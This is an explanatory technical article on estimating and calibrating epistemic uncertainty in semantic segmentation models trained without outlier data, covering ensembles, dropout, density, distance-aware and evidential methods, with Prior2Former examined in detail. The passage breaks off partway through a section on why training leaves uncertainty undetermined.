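# Miscalibrated epistemic uncertainty in semantic segmentation models trained without out-of-distribution examples

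## What do epistemic uncertainty and calibration mean in semantic segmentation?

Semantic segmentation is the computer-vision task of labelling every pixel of an image with a class, such as road, sidewalk, car or sky. Developers of automated vehicles use it to locate the drivable surface, and medical researchers use it to outline tumours and organs in scans. Many segmentation models also output an uncertainty score for each pixel, which is meant to be higher where the label is less reliable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's limited knowledge, and more suitable training data would reduce it. Calibration is how well the reported scores match how often the model is right. Estimating epistemic uncertainty and calibrating the scores are both hard when the images in use differ from the training images, and harder still when the developers had no examples of such images.

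Suppose that a network is trained only on images of city streets by day in good weather. Given a picture of a foggy road, it labels a long strip of the road as sidewalk with a probability of 97%. Only the road's appearance has changed, and the picture contains no strange object. A vehicle controller that relies on the 97% has no signal to slow down.

The 97% is invented, but the pattern is well documented. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street images from 50 European cities, on ACDC, a set of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with the best result on Cityscapes, segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the older ones. The gap between reported probability and actual accuracy grew about fortyfold for all of them, surely in part because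 it was so small to begin with. The newer networks segmented the ACDC scenes far better than the older ones did, but their probabilities were not clearly more accurate.

### What the network outputs for each pixel

For each pixel the network computes one number per class, called a logit and written $z_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

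If a network gives a pixel logits of 4, 1 and 0 for road, sidewalk and car, the softmax function converts them to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network labels the pixel as road, and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.936. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels and the usual label set has 19 classes, so one image yields about 40 million probabilities.

A pixel's probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, with no probability set aside for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit does not change them. A confidence of 0.936 for road therefore reflects how far the road logit exceeds those of the other known classes. It does not measure whether the network has been trained on similar pixels. Researchers have proposed other uncertainty scores for that purpose, some of which are not probabilities.

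### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A pixel in a foggy image can be hard to label for two reasons. Dense fog may hide the kerb so thoroughly that nobody could tell from the image where the road ends. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data and would remain however many training images were added. The kerb may also be visible enough, but the network fails because its training set contained no fog, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic.

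Much of the trouble that driving models have with weather appears to be epistemic in this sense. *ACDC* (2021), which introduced the adverse-weather images, reports that a network called HRNet performed poorly on them after training on Cityscapes alone. After training on both collections together, HRNet reached a mean intersection-over-union (the overlap of predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes) of 74.8% on the adverse images and 81.2% on Cityscapes. The architecture had enough capacity for both conditions, so the earlier poor results came from a lack of adverse-weather training data.

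The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that developers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too, by measuring additional features of the scene, such as a radar return from the hidden kerb. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features chosen.

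More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the term is often defined that way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample. A hidden coin flip decides the labels in region 1 but has no influence on those in region 0, and every training example comes from region 0. However large the training set grows, it contains no information about region 1, so the uncertainty there stays at its maximum. A single labelled example from region 1 would remove it entirely. If region 0 is clear weather and region 1 is fog, another million sunny images may not reduce the model's uncertainty on foggy roads.

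Fog is a milder case, because foggy streets have much in common with clear ones. Young also considers training sets in which a small share of the examples comes from region 1. If that share is one in ten thousand, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after training on 3,000 examples. This is why the definition above includes the word "suitable".

### Measuring disagreement between models

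Researchers commonly measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models that all fit the training data. One example is an ensemble of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere.

The standard formula uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. For $M$ models with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ on the same pixel, the decomposition is

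$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic term $I$ is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. An example with two models and two classes, say road and sidewalk, can show how it behaves. Values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

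| Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

When the models contradict each other, their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), and more than half of its entropy counts as epistemic uncertainty. When both models are undecided, the average and total uncertainty are the same, but all of that uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Confidence is 0.5 in both cases, so confidence alone cannot distinguish them, but the decomposition can.

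In the last row, the foggy road, both models assign sidewalk a probability of 90%, but the pixel is road. The mutual information is zero because it measures disagreement between the models and doesn't use the true label. Models trained on the same images can easily share a mistake. *Position* (2025) demonstrates this effect with an ensemble on a synthetic regression problem with almost no noise. Where the members shared a systematic bias, the epistemic estimate stayed low even though the prediction was wrong, and the error appeared in the aleatoric estimate instead.

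Another objection is that mutual information does not peak at what most people would call complete ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that regards every probability of "road" between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Its mutual information is only 0.193 nats, while a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, certainly road or certainly sidewalk, gets the maximum of 0.693. Mutual information is therefore defensible as a measure of disagreement, but less so as a measure of how much a model knows.

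*VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested how well aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated, first on artificial images of spheres and cubes and then on real images. In the artificial images, blurred borders created aleatoric uncertainty, and changes in colour, shape and position created epistemic uncertainty. On these images, the measures meant for aleatoric uncertainty followed the disagreement among simulated annotators, and the epistemic measures did not. On lung scans with four human annotators, the epistemic measures often followed annotator disagreement as well. They were still the best at distinguishing shifted images from ordinary ones on every data set, including a shift from computer-game streets to Cityscapes.

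Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, criticise one part of that design, the random flipping of class labels in the street scenes, as a poor imitation of real ambiguity. They compared 19 combinations of methods on three medical data sets and found that ensembles were best at separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They also describe "epistemic collapse", in which the sampled models make nearly the same prediction everywhere, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks to almost nothing and the total is almost entirely aleatoric. Most pixels then fall into the two lower rows of the table.

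### New objects and changed appearance

Test images can differ from training images in ways that call for different responses. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving model trained only on sunny streets. When the street is snowy, the model should still label cars as cars. But if a deer steps onto the road and "deer" is not one of the model's classes, any label it assigns would be wrong, so it should reject those pixels.

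*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the difference formally for segmentation. Let $P$ be the training distribution of images $X$ and their label maps $Y$, and let $Q$ be the distribution at test time. In training, each pixel's label comes from a set $\mathcal{Y}_{in}$ of $C$ classes.

- Covariate shift: the images change, $Q_X \neq P_X$, while the label set stays the same.
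- Semantic shift: the label set itself changes, $\mathcal{Y}_{test} \neq \mathcal{Y}_{in}$, for example because new classes appear.

This usage is common but not universal. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) complain that there is little consensus about covariate shift and define it in terms of image frequencies. Under their definition, the distribution of the image's coarse structure stays the same, while the distribution of fine detail given that structure changes. This fits sensor noise well but nightfall less well, since darkness alters large areas of the image and therefore the coarse structure too.

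Whether the classes change is a separate question from how much of the image changes. For example, Gao and colleagues discuss a car in an unusual colour, which is a covariate shift confined to a single object. The two combinations that matter most here are local anomalies and global shifts. A local anomaly, such as the deer, is an object of a class absent from training that covers part of an otherwise familiar image. A global shift, such as the snow or a different camera, city or time of day, affects the whole image while the classes stay the same.

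"Out-of-distribution" can describe an object or a whole image, so it is worth checking each time which one an author means. De Jorge and colleagues test both. Their main test treats an entire image from ACDC, or from a set of Indian street scenes, as out-of-distribution and averages the confidence over all its pixels. In a supplementary test, they look for regions of the Indian images that show classes missing from Cityscapes, such as rickshaws and billboards. The Indian images combine a global shift with local anomalies, as real deployments often do.

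The right amount of uncertainty also differs between local anomalies and global shifts. The network mislabels every pixel of a local anomaly by construction, so high uncertainty is always appropriate there. Under a global shift, it mislabels some pixels but still gets many right. Uncertainty that rises across the whole image in light rain is a false alarm if the network still finds the road, while uncertainty that stays low in fog misses an error if the network loses the road. The uncertainty score therefore has to track the errors, which is harder than detecting that the image has changed.

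### Calibration and ranking

Two properties describe how well a score follows the errors.

A segmentation model's probabilities are calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence, 90% should be labeled correctly. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

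Ranking quality is how reliably an uncertainty score is higher for misclassified pixels than for correct ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it also applies to scores that are not probabilities. It matters most when a system sets aside its least certain pixels for a second check.

A model can rank pixels well by confidence and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, a model might label 60% of an image's pixels correctly. If it gives every correct pixel a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its ranking is perfect, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by almost 39 percentage points. If it gives every pixel 0.60, its calibration is perfect, but its ranking is no better than chance.

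The term "calibration" can mislead here, because Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, use it for how well uncertainty correlates with model performance under a shift, which is closer to ranking quality. They still have a good reason for wanting such a test, because predicting a model's errors requires taking that model into account. Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't test the particular model, since a separate program could do it without seeing the model's predictions.

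### Training without outlier data

Outlier data are images or pixels that developers add to training to represent the unknown, usually so that the network learns to be uncertain about them. Gao and colleagues list several kinds. One method takes whole photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and trains the network towards maximum entropy on them. Another cuts objects out of such photographs and pastes them into street images. Gao and colleagues use an image generator to redraw the scene with the new object in it and with varied weather, which avoids the visible edges that pasting leaves.

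A less obvious source of out-of-distribution examples is the "void" region, an area that annotators left without a class because none fitted. Void regions are already in the training set, so using them requires no extra data. But they contain real objects outside the class list, so a network that learns to flag them has been trained on out-of-distribution examples.

Training without out-of-distribution examples can be defined more or less strictly. *Prior2Former* (Schmidt, Körner and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, which excludes real and synthetic outliers, contrastive training on void regions (which pushes those pixels away from the known classes), post-training adjustments that use outliers, and large external models trained on a vast range of objects. This leaves only the ordinary training set and its labels. Even this exclusion is imperfect, because segmentation networks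 commonly start from weights pretrained on general photographs, which include many animals and pieces of furniture.

The main reason to train without out-of-distribution examples is that nobody can sample the unknown in advance. Any collection of outliers reflects someone's guess about what might turn up on the road, and a network that learns to be uncertain about that collection may not be uncertain about anything else. Schmidt and colleagues add that benchmark anomalies often satisfy the assumptions behind the outlier data, so a high score may show little more than that the two resemble each other. They note that the rules for out-of-distribution detection in image classification forbid such data for this reason, while practice in anomaly segmentation is looser.

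Methods that follow this restriction score lower on OoDIS, a benchmark for finding and separating individual anomalous objects. Prior2Former reached an average precision of 3.2 out of 100, up from 0.2 for the best previous method under the same restriction. Mask2Anomaly, which trains on outlier data, reached 13.7, and UGainS, which also uses an external model, reached 25.2. The gap could mean that outlier data help, or that the benchmark's anomalies resemble the training outliers, and these figures cannot show which. A fair test would need anomalies unlike any in the outlier data.

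The argument is slightly different for global shifts, because developers can photograph fog but not every combination of weather, light, place and camera that a vehicle will meet. Pasting objects into clear daytime streets provides no examples of these combinations.

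## How can a model estimate uncertainty without outlier data?

Without outlier data, developers have to build an uncertainty score from the training images, their labels and the network itself. They can compare several networks' predictions for the same pixel, check whether the pixel's internal features resemble those of training pixels, or have the network predict how much evidence supports its label. Training constrains each of these measures for familiar pixels, and the values should be different for unfamiliar ones. Developers cannot use the training set to check whether they are, because it contains no unfamiliar pixels.

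The simplest of these scores, the standardised maximum logit, leaves the network unchanged. It compares the largest logit at a pixel with the values that are usual for the predicted class:

$$U_{\text{SML}} = -\frac{z_{\hat c} - \mu_{\hat c}}{\sigma_{\hat c}}$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted class, $z_{\hat c}$ is its logit, and $\mu_{\hat c}$ and $\sigma_{\hat c}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to the class. Suppose the largest logit averages 12 on road pixels and 6 on pole pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A pixel whose largest logit is 7 then scores 2.5 if the network classifies it as road, which is suspicious, and −0.5 if the network classifies it as a pole, which is normal. Without the standardisation, pole pixels would look suspicious because their largest logits are usually lower.

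Unlike confidence, this score uses the absolute size of the logits. If a strange object matches no class well, its largest logit should be low, even if one class scores far above the others.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Deep ensembles score each pixel by the mutual information described above. Monte Carlo dropout computes the same quantity from several predictions of a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and processes the image several times, so each run uses a different subset of the network's units. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classes this method as a form of approximate Bayesian inference, in which the partial networks stand in for the many weight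 settings that would fit the training data.

Like the members of an ensemble, the thinned networks should make different predictions on unfamiliar input, because training pushed them towards the same labels only on the training pixels.

How far they diverge also depends on settings unrelated to the image. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, added dropout to DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, just before its final classification layer. Higher dropout rates improved calibration but worsened segmentation, so they settled on a rate of 0.1. They used two runs per image and found that using up to 20 did not improve calibration. Postels and colleagues used a rate of 0.4 in their segmentation network. The same foggy pixel could have quite different mutual information at these two rates.

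Pavlitska and colleagues also tried a variation on the ensemble called a mixture of experts. They trained one network on city streets and another on motorways, then trained a small gating network to weight the two for each image. The experts' disagreement again serves as the uncertainty score. How evenly the gating network weighted the experts added little as a second signal, because it was almost the same on ordinary test images as on scenes of a kind absent from training.

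All these methods require extra computation. When Postels and colleagues timed an image classifier, ten dropout runs took 5.17 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for a single ordinary run. An ensemble also multiplies the training time and memory. A vehicle has to process many large images a second, so much of the later research has focused on single-pass methods.

### Densities fitted to hidden features

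Just before its output layer, a segmentation network holds a list of numbers for each location in the image, called a feature vector. The vectors of road pixels tend to lie close together, as do those of cars or sky. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses this by fitting one Gaussian distribution per class to the feature vectors of training pixels after training. For a new pixel with feature vector $h$, the score is

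$$U_{\text{DDU}} = -\max_c \log \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of class $c$. The score is low if $h$ lies near the centre of some class and grows with the squared distance from it. In the simplest case, with unit variance in every direction, a vector at distance 1 from the nearest centre scores 0.5 above the minimum, and one at distance 5 scores 12.5 above it. MIR, a closely related method, adds up the density over all the Gaussians instead of taking the highest. Its score therefore expresses only how common the features are, whichever class the network predicts.

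*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) found that one set of Gaussians can serve all positions in a fully convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere in the image. Fitting a separate set for each position would be impractical. Postels and colleagues also shared one set across positions for MIR. They compressed their network's feature vectors from 1,024 numbers to 32, then fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 vectors drawn at random from the training set. They enlarged the resulting map of scores to the size of the image, since the network computes features on a coarser grid.

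An unfamiliar pixel gets a high uncertainty score only if its features differ from those of training pixels, and they may not. Training a network to separate 19 classes does not require it to keep information that doesn't help with that task. The network may discard whatever distinguishes a deer from a pedestrian and give both the same features, a problem known as feature collapse.

High test accuracy does not show that a network keeps the features of different classes apart. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on a toy problem with two classes, and both reached about 99% accuracy. When projected onto a plane, the features of the two classes overlapped heavily in one network but stayed apart in the other, which had an extra layer designed to prevent the overlap.

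MIR counters feature collapse by having a small decoder reconstruct the input image from the network's features during training, so the features must retain more than the class labels require. Franchi and colleagues object that reconstruction is hard at high resolution and may lead the network to concentrate on useless detail. DDU instead limits how much the layers can stretch or compress distances, with a technique also used by the distance-aware methods described next.

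Postels and colleagues raise a more general concern about density scores. Much of the information in features is irrelevant to whether the label is right, so a pixel can have unusual features and a correct label. Their experiments under distribution shift, covered in a later section, support this.

### Distance-aware output layers

An ordinary output layer can become more confident as a pixel's features move away from the training data. The layer multiplies the feature vector by fixed weights, so doubling every feature doubles the logits (ignoring constant terms). In the earlier example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 gave road a probability of 0.936. Doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises the probability to 0.997, even though the features may now lie far from anything in the training set. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) attributes this to relying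 on distance from the decision boundary, the line where the network switches from one class to another, and argues that distance from the training data should count equally.

Its method, SNGP, replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each logit a variance as well as a mean. The layer first transforms the feature vector into a new vector $\phi$ using random cosine functions. The variance is then

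$$\sigma^2 = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and the weights $w_i$ are positive. Each training example shrinks the variance in its own direction. In directions that no example covers, the variance stays at its starting value. The training procedure in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) updates $\Sigma^{-1}$ after each batch of examples, which adds little to the cost.

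At test time, SNGP combines the two distances by shrinking the logits where the variance is high:

$$\tilde z_c = \frac{z_c}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda \sigma^2}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of the effect, and Postels and colleagues set it to 25 for segmentation. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 stay as they are if the variance is zero. With a variance of 0.6 the denominator is 4, so the logits become 1, 0.25 and 0 and the confidence drops from 0.936 to 0.543. For the uncertainty score, SNGP uses

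$$U_{\text{SNGP}} = \frac{C}{C + \sum_c e^{\tilde z_c}}$$

with $C$ the number of classes. In this example, it rises from 0.05 to 0.37. SNGP thus yields both a calibratable probability and a score, and both take the prediction into account, which MIR's density does not.

Distance between features is only informative if it reflects distance between inputs. The usual requirement is that, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with features $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_2)$,

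$$L_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because different inputs must get different features. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps.

SNGP and DDU try to keep the features of different inputs apart using spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the layer stretches distances by at most a factor $c$. This relies on residual layers, which compute $x + g(x)$ from an input $x$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most $c < 1$, the outputs for two inputs are at least $(1-c)$ times as far apart as the inputs.

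This guarantee is weak in a deep network. With $c = 0.5$, sixteen consecutive layers are guaranteed to preserve only $0.5^{16}$ of the original distance, or about 0.0015%. The guarantee disappears once $c$ reaches 1. Postels and colleagues found that $c = 6$ worked best for SNGP in segmentation, so the guarantee cannot explain any protection their network had against feature collapse.

Another objection is that spectral normalisation uses the ordinary geometric distance between lists of pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much two images differ in content. Moving a picture of a fence sideways by a few pixels changes many values, although the scene is the same.

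Postels and colleagues applied SNGP to segmentation by running the same Gaussian process at every location of the feature map. In their timings on the image classifier, SNGP took 0.44 milliseconds per image, DDU 0.49 and MIR 0.55, all within 0.2 milliseconds of the 0.36 for an ordinary run. SNGP roughly doubled the training time.

LDU, a method from Franchi and colleagues, avoids the distance constraint. It learns a set of reference vectors called prototypes and describes each pixel by its similarity to them. A small additional network uses these similarities to predict how large the segmentation error will be. This ties the uncertainty score directly to errors, but only to errors on training images, so the additional network must also extrapolate when the weather changes.

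### Evidential heads and posterior networks

Evidential methods have the network predict its own uncertainty. Instead of one probability per class, the output layer produces a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The expected probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / S$, where $S = \sum_c \alpha_c$. The $\alpha_c$ act like counts of past observations, so their total is meant to measure how much evidence is behind the prediction. In the common version, each $\alpha_c$ is 1 plus the evidence for class $c$, and the uncertainty is $u = C / S$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

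Two of the examples below come from the survey by Gao and colleagues. The last row shows a network with no evidence at all.

| $\alpha$ for three classes | Expected probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.2, 1.2) | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.68 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

The last two rows have the same expected probabilities and therefore the same confidence. However, (10, 10, 10) indicates strong evidence that the pixel is ambiguous, as at a blurred boundary, while (1, 1, 1) indicates no evidence at all. A single network can therefore represent a distinction that otherwise requires several networks and their mutual information.

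Developers hope that a network that has learned to produce evidence for familiar patterns will produce little when those patterns are missing. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training achieves this, as the next section explains. Some developers add out-of-distribution samples to encourage it, which the survey treats as a separate line of research.

Posterior networks build the link to the training data into the formula. PostNet, the best-known example, learns a separate density over feature vectors for each class and sets

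$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(h \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples of class $c$. With 1,000 examples, a density of 0.5 gives $\alpha_c = 501$ and a density of 0.0001 gives 1.1. A density must integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere, and evidence has to fall off somewhere. An ordinary evidential head has no such limit. PostNet still depends on informative features, however, and Postels and colleagues could not extend it to segmentation. Its training was unstable unless the feature vectors had ten numbers or fewer, and its accuracy on a 100-class image set was then only 52%, against 61% for an ordinary network.

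Evidential heads have been easier to apply to segmentation. U3HS (Gasperini et al., 2023) adds a Dirichlet head to DeepLabv3+ and groups uncertain pixels into separate unknown objects. It uses no outlier data but is less accurate on the known classes. Hammam (2026), in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, also uses a Dirichlet layer and takes the sum of its parameters $\alpha_c$ directly as the score for finding unknown objects. Hammam reports better segmentation than the baseline models and fewer overconfident mistakes.

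### Prior2Former

Prior2Former, the method by Schmidt and colleagues, applies evidential learning to Mask2Former, a network that predicts whole masks instead of labelling each pixel separately. Mask2Former uses a fixed number of candidate masks, 200 in their experiments. It computes a vector for each mask and each pixel, and the dot product of a mask's vector and a pixel's vector determines the probability that the pixel belongs to the mask. A separate output gives each mask a class, or marks it as "no object" if it isn't needed for the image. The score of a class at a pixel is the sum, over all masks, of the mask's class probability times the pixel's membership probability. For example, a mask that is road with probability 0.9 and contains the pixel with probability 0.8 adds 0.72 to the road score.

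Prior2Former replaces the membership probability with a Beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet. Each mask now has two vectors. Their dot products with the pixel's vector, after a function that makes them positive and the addition of 1, give $\alpha$, the evidence that the pixel belongs to the mask, and $\beta$, the evidence that it does not. The membership probability and the evidential uncertainty are

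$$M = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad U_{\text{evi}} = -(\alpha + \beta)$$

For example, $(\alpha, \beta) = (4, 2)$ and $(400, 200)$ both give a membership probability of 0.667, but the standard deviation of the Beta distribution is 0.18 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The estimate is therefore much less uncertain when the evidence is high.

#### Training

During training, the network pairs each labelled region with the candidate mask that fits it best and then minimises the sum of three losses:

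$$\mathcal{L} = 2.0\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 5.0\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sDice}} + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{evi}}$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ trains the mask classes. The symmetric Dice loss measures how well the predicted mask overlaps the true one, and how well the areas outside the two masks overlap. Most pixels lie outside any given mask, so without this symmetry training would mainly adjust $\beta$.

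The evidential loss for each pixel is $-\log \text{Beta}(Y \mid \alpha, \beta)$, where $Y$ is 1 inside the true mask and 0 outside. As written, this loss is infinite, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ always exceed 1 here, which makes the Beta density zero at both 0 and 1. A working implementation must soften the labels slightly or use a related formula.

With a label softened to 0.99, the loss is −1.2 for the confident, correct prediction (20, 2), 2.8 for the vague prediction (2, 2), and 81 for the confident, wrong prediction (2, 20). The loss therefore encourages the network to build up evidence where it is right and keep it low where it might be wrong. Of the three losses, only this one depends on the total evidence, since the Dice loss uses only the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ and the cross-entropy uses neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$.

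Evidence also determines which pixels the network trains on. Computing the losses at every pixel would be expensive, so Mask2Former uses a sample. Prior2Former fills 75% of the sample with the pixels that have the least total evidence and draws the remaining 25% at random. Without this rule, average precision on Lost & Found, a set of street scenes with small obstacles on the road, fell from 66.6 to 23.1. (Average precision summarises how well a score separates anomalies from everything else, with 100 as the maximum.)

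#### The final score

To score a pixel, Prior2Former discards the masks marked "no object" and picks the mask $i^*$ with the largest $\alpha$ at that pixel. It then multiplies that mask's class confidence $p_C^*$ by the membership probability:

$$U = -\,p_C^* \cdot \frac{\alpha_{i^*}}{\alpha_{i^*} + \beta_{i^*}}$$

The score ranges from −1 for a certain pixel to 0 for a very uncertain one. Multiplying $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, so the total evidence cancels out, although Schmidt and colleagues describe the score as class confidence re-weighted by evidential uncertainty.

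| $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Total evidence | Class confidence | Membership | Score $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 6 | 0.9 | 0.667 | −0.60 |
| (400, 200) | 600 | 0.9 | 0.667 | −0.60 |
| (300, 300) | 600 | 0.9 | 0.500 | −0.45 |

The first two pixels get the same score although their evidence differs a hundredfold. The third has as much evidence as the second but counts as more uncertain than either, because its evidence is split between inside and outside. Such a split is typical of a pixel on the border between two regions, where the uncertainty is aleatoric. Schmidt and colleagues observe that Prior2Former marks some borders between classes as anomalies, but they leave the problem to future work.

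Once the network is trained, evidence affects the score only through the ratio and the choice of mask. Suppose one mask has (400, 200) at a pixel and another has (5, 1.25). The second has the higher membership probability, 0.8 against 0.667, but Prior2Former picks the first because its $\alpha$ is larger. With a class confidence of 0.9 for both masks, the score is −0.60 instead of the −0.72 that the second mask would give.

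This choice seems to matter a lot. Schmidt and colleagues compared their score with Mask2Former's usual prediction uncertainty, computed on Prior2Former. Their score raised average precision from 48.6 to 58.6 on Road Anomaly, a set of photographs with animals and other unexpected objects on roads. On Lost & Found, it reduced the share of normal pixels flagged from 88.4% to 16.8% when the threshold was set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. They did not test total evidence as the final score in this comparison or their other ablations, so it is unclear whether the cancellation helps or hurts.

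#### Results on anomalies

Prior2Former segments the known classes about as accurately as Mask2Former, with a mean intersection-over-union on Cityscapes of 77.0% against 77.3%. A plain Dirichlet head on the same network reaches only 64.5%.

For individual objects, Prior2Former thresholds the score and groups the remaining pixels by the similarity of their vectors. The table breaks down the OoDIS results given earlier by data set:

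| Method | Outlier data | External model | Lost & Found | Road Anomaly | Road Obstacles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS | no | no | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Prior2Former | no | no | 5.60 | 0.59 | 2.25 | 3.21 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | no | 11.73 | 4.78 | 17.23 | 13.73 |
| UGainS | yes | yes | 27.14 | 11.42 | 27.22 | 25.19 |

The figures are average precision out of 100. Schmidt and colleagues report the overall values, which are not plain averages of the other three. Prior2Former's overall result is about 17 times that of U3HS, but U3HS found almost no anomalous objects. Prior2Former also finds almost none on Road Anomaly, even though its score separates anomalous pixels from normal ones fairly well on the public part of that data set. Separating pixels is easier, because an object counts as found only if the predicted outline overlaps it well enough. Even so, catching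 95% of the anomalous pixels on Road Anomaly means flagging 46% of the normal ones.

Prior2Former's advantage is smaller against other methods that Schmidt and colleagues retrained without outlier data and combined with the Prior2Former grouping step. On full-size Lost & Found images, Prior2Former reached a panoptic quality of 22.1 on unknown objects, against 21.1 for Mask2Anomaly. Panoptic quality combines how many objects a method finds with how well it outlines them. Some of the improvement over U3HS may therefore come from Mask2Former and the pixel grouping, with the Beta head adding a modest amount.

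#### Weather and light

Schmidt and colleagues did not test calibration under changes of weather or light, in either the main experiments or the appendices. They report no expected calibration error, and their tests on unfamiliar data measure how well the method detects unknown objects. Their training set-up suggests that the score does react to global shifts. They randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the Cityscapes images because different lighting, especially in the sky, could otherwise produce high anomaly scores.

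They also changed the threshold between data sets. For Lost & Found, they flagged pixels scoring above −0.6, which is two standard deviations above the training set average. Uncertainty was higher throughout the Road Anomaly and Road Obstacles images, which they attribute to unusual scenes and conditions, so they raised the threshold to −0.4, or 3.5 standard deviations above the average. These figures imply a training average of about −0.87 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. The adjustment prevented false alarms on the benchmark, but it required knowing in advance that the images would be unusual. A vehicle driving into fog would have to detect the change itself before adjusting its threshold.

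## Why does training leave uncertainty undetermined on unfamiliar images?

Prior2Former's score rose on unusual street scenes, but nothing in its training fixed how far it should rise, or even that it should rise at all. Training adjusts a network's weights $\phi$ to reduce the average loss over $N$ labelled pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

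Here $f_\phi(x_i)$ is the network's output at pixel $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ measures the error. Foggy pixels that are not in the sum do not affect it.

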